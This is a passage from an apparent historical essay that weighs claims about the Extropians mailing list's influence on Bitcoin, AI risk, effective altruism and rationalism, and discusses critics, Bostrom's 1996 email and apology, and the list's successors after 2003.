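Even an accurate roster shows only who could have met whom. Jon Evans (2022) made the strongest claim of this kind in *Extropia's Children, Chapter 1*. He introduced his series with a "teenage supergenius", Yudkowsky, who joined a mailing list in the nineties, an "odd seed" that he said led to effective altruism, the AI risk movement, some bizarre cults and the birth of Bitcoin. Yudkowsky later wrote a popular Harry Potter novel that drew readers to his ideas.

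For AI risk, this account simplifies a real connection. For Bitcoin, its dates are wrong, because Finney joined the list in August 1991 and wrote about electronic cash in the magazine in 1993, more than three years before Yudkowsky's first known message. The Bitcoin white paper cites Dai's proposal for electronic money, which is good evidence of influence, but Dai had announced that proposal on the Cypherpunks mailing list. Effective altruism also drew on other sources, including the philosopher Peter Singer's arguments about the duty to help people in poverty.

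It would be unfair to judge the seven chapters by their tagline, which had to attract readers. *Extropia's Children Redux* (Evans, 2023) collects them with updates, including one on how the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX affected effective altruism. Evans's subject was a network of people, so a roster was a sensible place to start.

Anders Sandberg, a former member, made narrower claims that are easier to test. In remarks that (Roughly) Daily reprinted, he credited Bostrom with discovering how much existential risk matters for thinking about the long-term future, and Yudkowsky with having "refined thinking about AI" in a way that led the AI safety community to form. "Refined" fits, since Good and others had the basic ideas much earlier. Sandberg is not a neutral witness, since he worked for years at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, but he knew the people and described what they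 did as well as the fact that they were there.

### McFadzean's lineage

*The Future Is Extropian* summarises the longest argument for the list's influence, a November 2025 essay by the man who ran its server. He administered the list in 1996, was a director of the Institute from 2001 to 2004, and spent part of that time at the AI company a2i2 with Peter Voss and Shane Legg. Legg later co-founded DeepMind. These details suggest that the essay's author is David McFadzean.

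He argued that Bitcoin, research on general AI, the rationalist movement, prediction markets and the study of existential risk share a single lineage, and that it is no coincidence they all have roots in the Extropian community. He called the list a "distributed research environment" in which cryptographers, economists, philosophers and others tested each other's ideas. He thought the list worked because members criticised each other directly but in good faith, cared more about clarity than credentials, and were willing to change their minds.

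McFadzean's description fits the list's better discussions. In 2000, Yudkowsky admitted that he had been cavalier about Friendly AI, and in 1993, Tim Starr promptly apologized for a misattributed quotation. But Starr also cut out an argument he could not answer, and the managers tried ratings and quotas to reduce the noise.

The claim about lineage is harder to assess. People interested in cryptography, free markets and thinking machines might have joined the list because of those interests, and might have done the same work if they had never joined. The list would then have brought them together without causing what they did. The unsigned summary includes this possibility, along with the question of how much of the essay is an attempt to claim credit, since McFadzean presents his own philosophical project as a continuation of the Extropian tradition.

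His best argument concerns people who carried ideas between groups, because they leave evidence a historian can follow. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, for example, traces Dai from Cypherpunks in the mid-1990s to the Extropians between 1997 and 2003, then to SL4 and, from 2009, to LessWrong. A reader can check whether an argument Dai made in one place reappeared in the next.

The timeline mostly includes threads that Dai started, and its compiler acknowledges that it probably misses substantial posts in other threads. The same rule would be a bigger problem for a timeline of Yudkowsky's posts, because nearly all his known messages about friendly AI from September and October 2000 are replies. Listing only the threads he started would leave out most of the evidence for when he began using the term.

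A historian needs a chain of contacts around a particular idea to show influence. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, for example, disagreed on the list in 1998 about whether to build morality into a superintelligence. Yudkowsky later changed his mind, and Bostrom cited him in 2003. This doesn't prove influence, because Yudkowsky may have changed his mind for other reasons, but it is much better evidence than the fact that both men were on the list.

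### Critics who relied on the magazine

The Extropians' critics have made even less use of the messages. James Hughes, the sociologist who posted the Yale conference programme in 2003, wrote a political history of the movement. *The Politics of Transhumanism* describes "radical libertarianism" as an outlook shared by most of the young, well-educated American men whom the list attracted. His evidence for the editors' politics comes from the magazine, including Bell's essay on privately produced law and More's on spontaneous order.

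The editors certainly were libertarians, and the archive could help to show whether most subscribers agreed with them. It shows some variety. In 1993 Rich Walker complained that the owners of robots would keep the profits while most people lost their jobs, and Edward O'Connell called himself barely Extropian. Not all the prominent members were American. Sandberg was Swedish, Broderick was Australian, and Bostrom was a Swede studying in London. A few exceptions don't refute a claim about "most", and Hughes knew the group well. But a random sample of messages on politics would be a better test than the views of two editors.

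Critics in the early 1990s had good reason to ignore the list, because they could not quote it without permission. According to IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, another copy of Hughes's paper, the journalist Ed Regis attended the first Extropian conference and made the group much better known with a 1994 article in *Wired*. Two years later, another *Wired* writer, Paulina Borsook, accused More of selfishness, elitism and escapism in a debate on the magazine's website. Both writers relied on what the Extropians said and did in public. The public archive was only just beginning when Borsook and More debated, but later writers kept using the same few sources.

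*The Subculture* describes a small, local Californian scene, with costumes, a special handshake and a clubhouse called Nextropia. About a decade later, Hughes wrote that most people who considered themselves Extropians had never met another one. Both may be right about different people. Accounts of the parties cover a few dozen Californians in the early 1990s, when the list had already begun to attract people who would never go to one.

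A history can rely on the magazine and still be fair. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* is openly hostile, and makes fun of the magazine's adverts for mail-order smart drugs and its instructions for visualising one's "Optimal Person". It quotes More's prediction that parents would choose their children's genes, which many readers will find alarming. But it also includes his next point, an objection to authoritarian government, which makes clear that he was not proposing a state breeding programme.

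### Bostrom's old email

The archive drew the most public attention over a case unrelated to AI. Bostrom wrote in *Apology for an Old Email* (January 2023) that somebody was searching the list for embarrassing posts. He expected them to pick out the most offensive material and frame it maliciously, so he published the worst of his own first. The Daily Beast reported that the 26-year-old email used a racial slur and called Black people less intelligent than white people.

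Bostrom called the message disgusting and rejected it completely. He said that it came from a discussion about offensive content and offensive ways of communicating, and that he had apologised within 24 hours of sending it. Oxford University ended an investigation in August 2023, saying that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology that January was sincere.

Anyone who quotes the email should say what the discussion was about and that he apologised the next day. A historian should not use this context to make his words sound milder, but leaving out the apology would suggest that he stood by the message. Quoting den Otter's slogan about sparing no flesh without his later explanation would be wrong for the same reason. Admirers can be just as misleading when they pick out the handful of posts that now look prophetic from a list that carried more than a thousand messages a month.

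Bostrom thought it would probably have been best for everything on the list to be "buried and forgotten". He remembered a very noisy, unmoderated forum, and argued that people had since taken its good ideas elsewhere and written them up more readably. His papers are better than his posts, but they don't show when he had the ideas or whom he was arguing with. The earliest firm date for "existential risk" in his sense comes from a message he sent to the list in May 2001.

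He described the list as a forum of the mid-1990s to which he had occasionally posted for a few years as a student in London, but that message shows he was still using it in 2001 to announce one of the most influential papers of his career.

### The list after 2003

Boyd Kane made fewer historical claims than anyone else in this section. In *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, he wrote that he had enjoyed looking for predictions that turned out right or wrong. He also made the common assumption that the old list had "kinda fizzled out" in 2003.

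A member of both lists corrected Kane and suggested he check how many of the old list's most frequent posters were also on the new one. Kane soon added the newer messages, which almost doubled the size of his collection. His mistake was understandable, because the copies of the old archive stop in 2003 and don't direct readers to the new list.

Members now call the successor list ExI-Chat, according to Turing Church, and a group of Extropians has founded another list, Extropolis, as an open forum for all sorts of topics, including controversial ones. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports an online meeting at which some of the best-known members, More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky, argued about the future of AI. The article calls the original list the birthplace of today's transhumanist futurism, though *Extropy* magazine was three years older and had brought the first members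 together.

The member who corrected Kane thought the tone of the discussions had changed as some of the old predictions started to come true. He wrote that discussing self-improving AI as a future hypothetical was different from discussing it when there were at least arguable examples in public. A history that ends in 2003 leaves out what the people who made those predictions said once such examples appeared.
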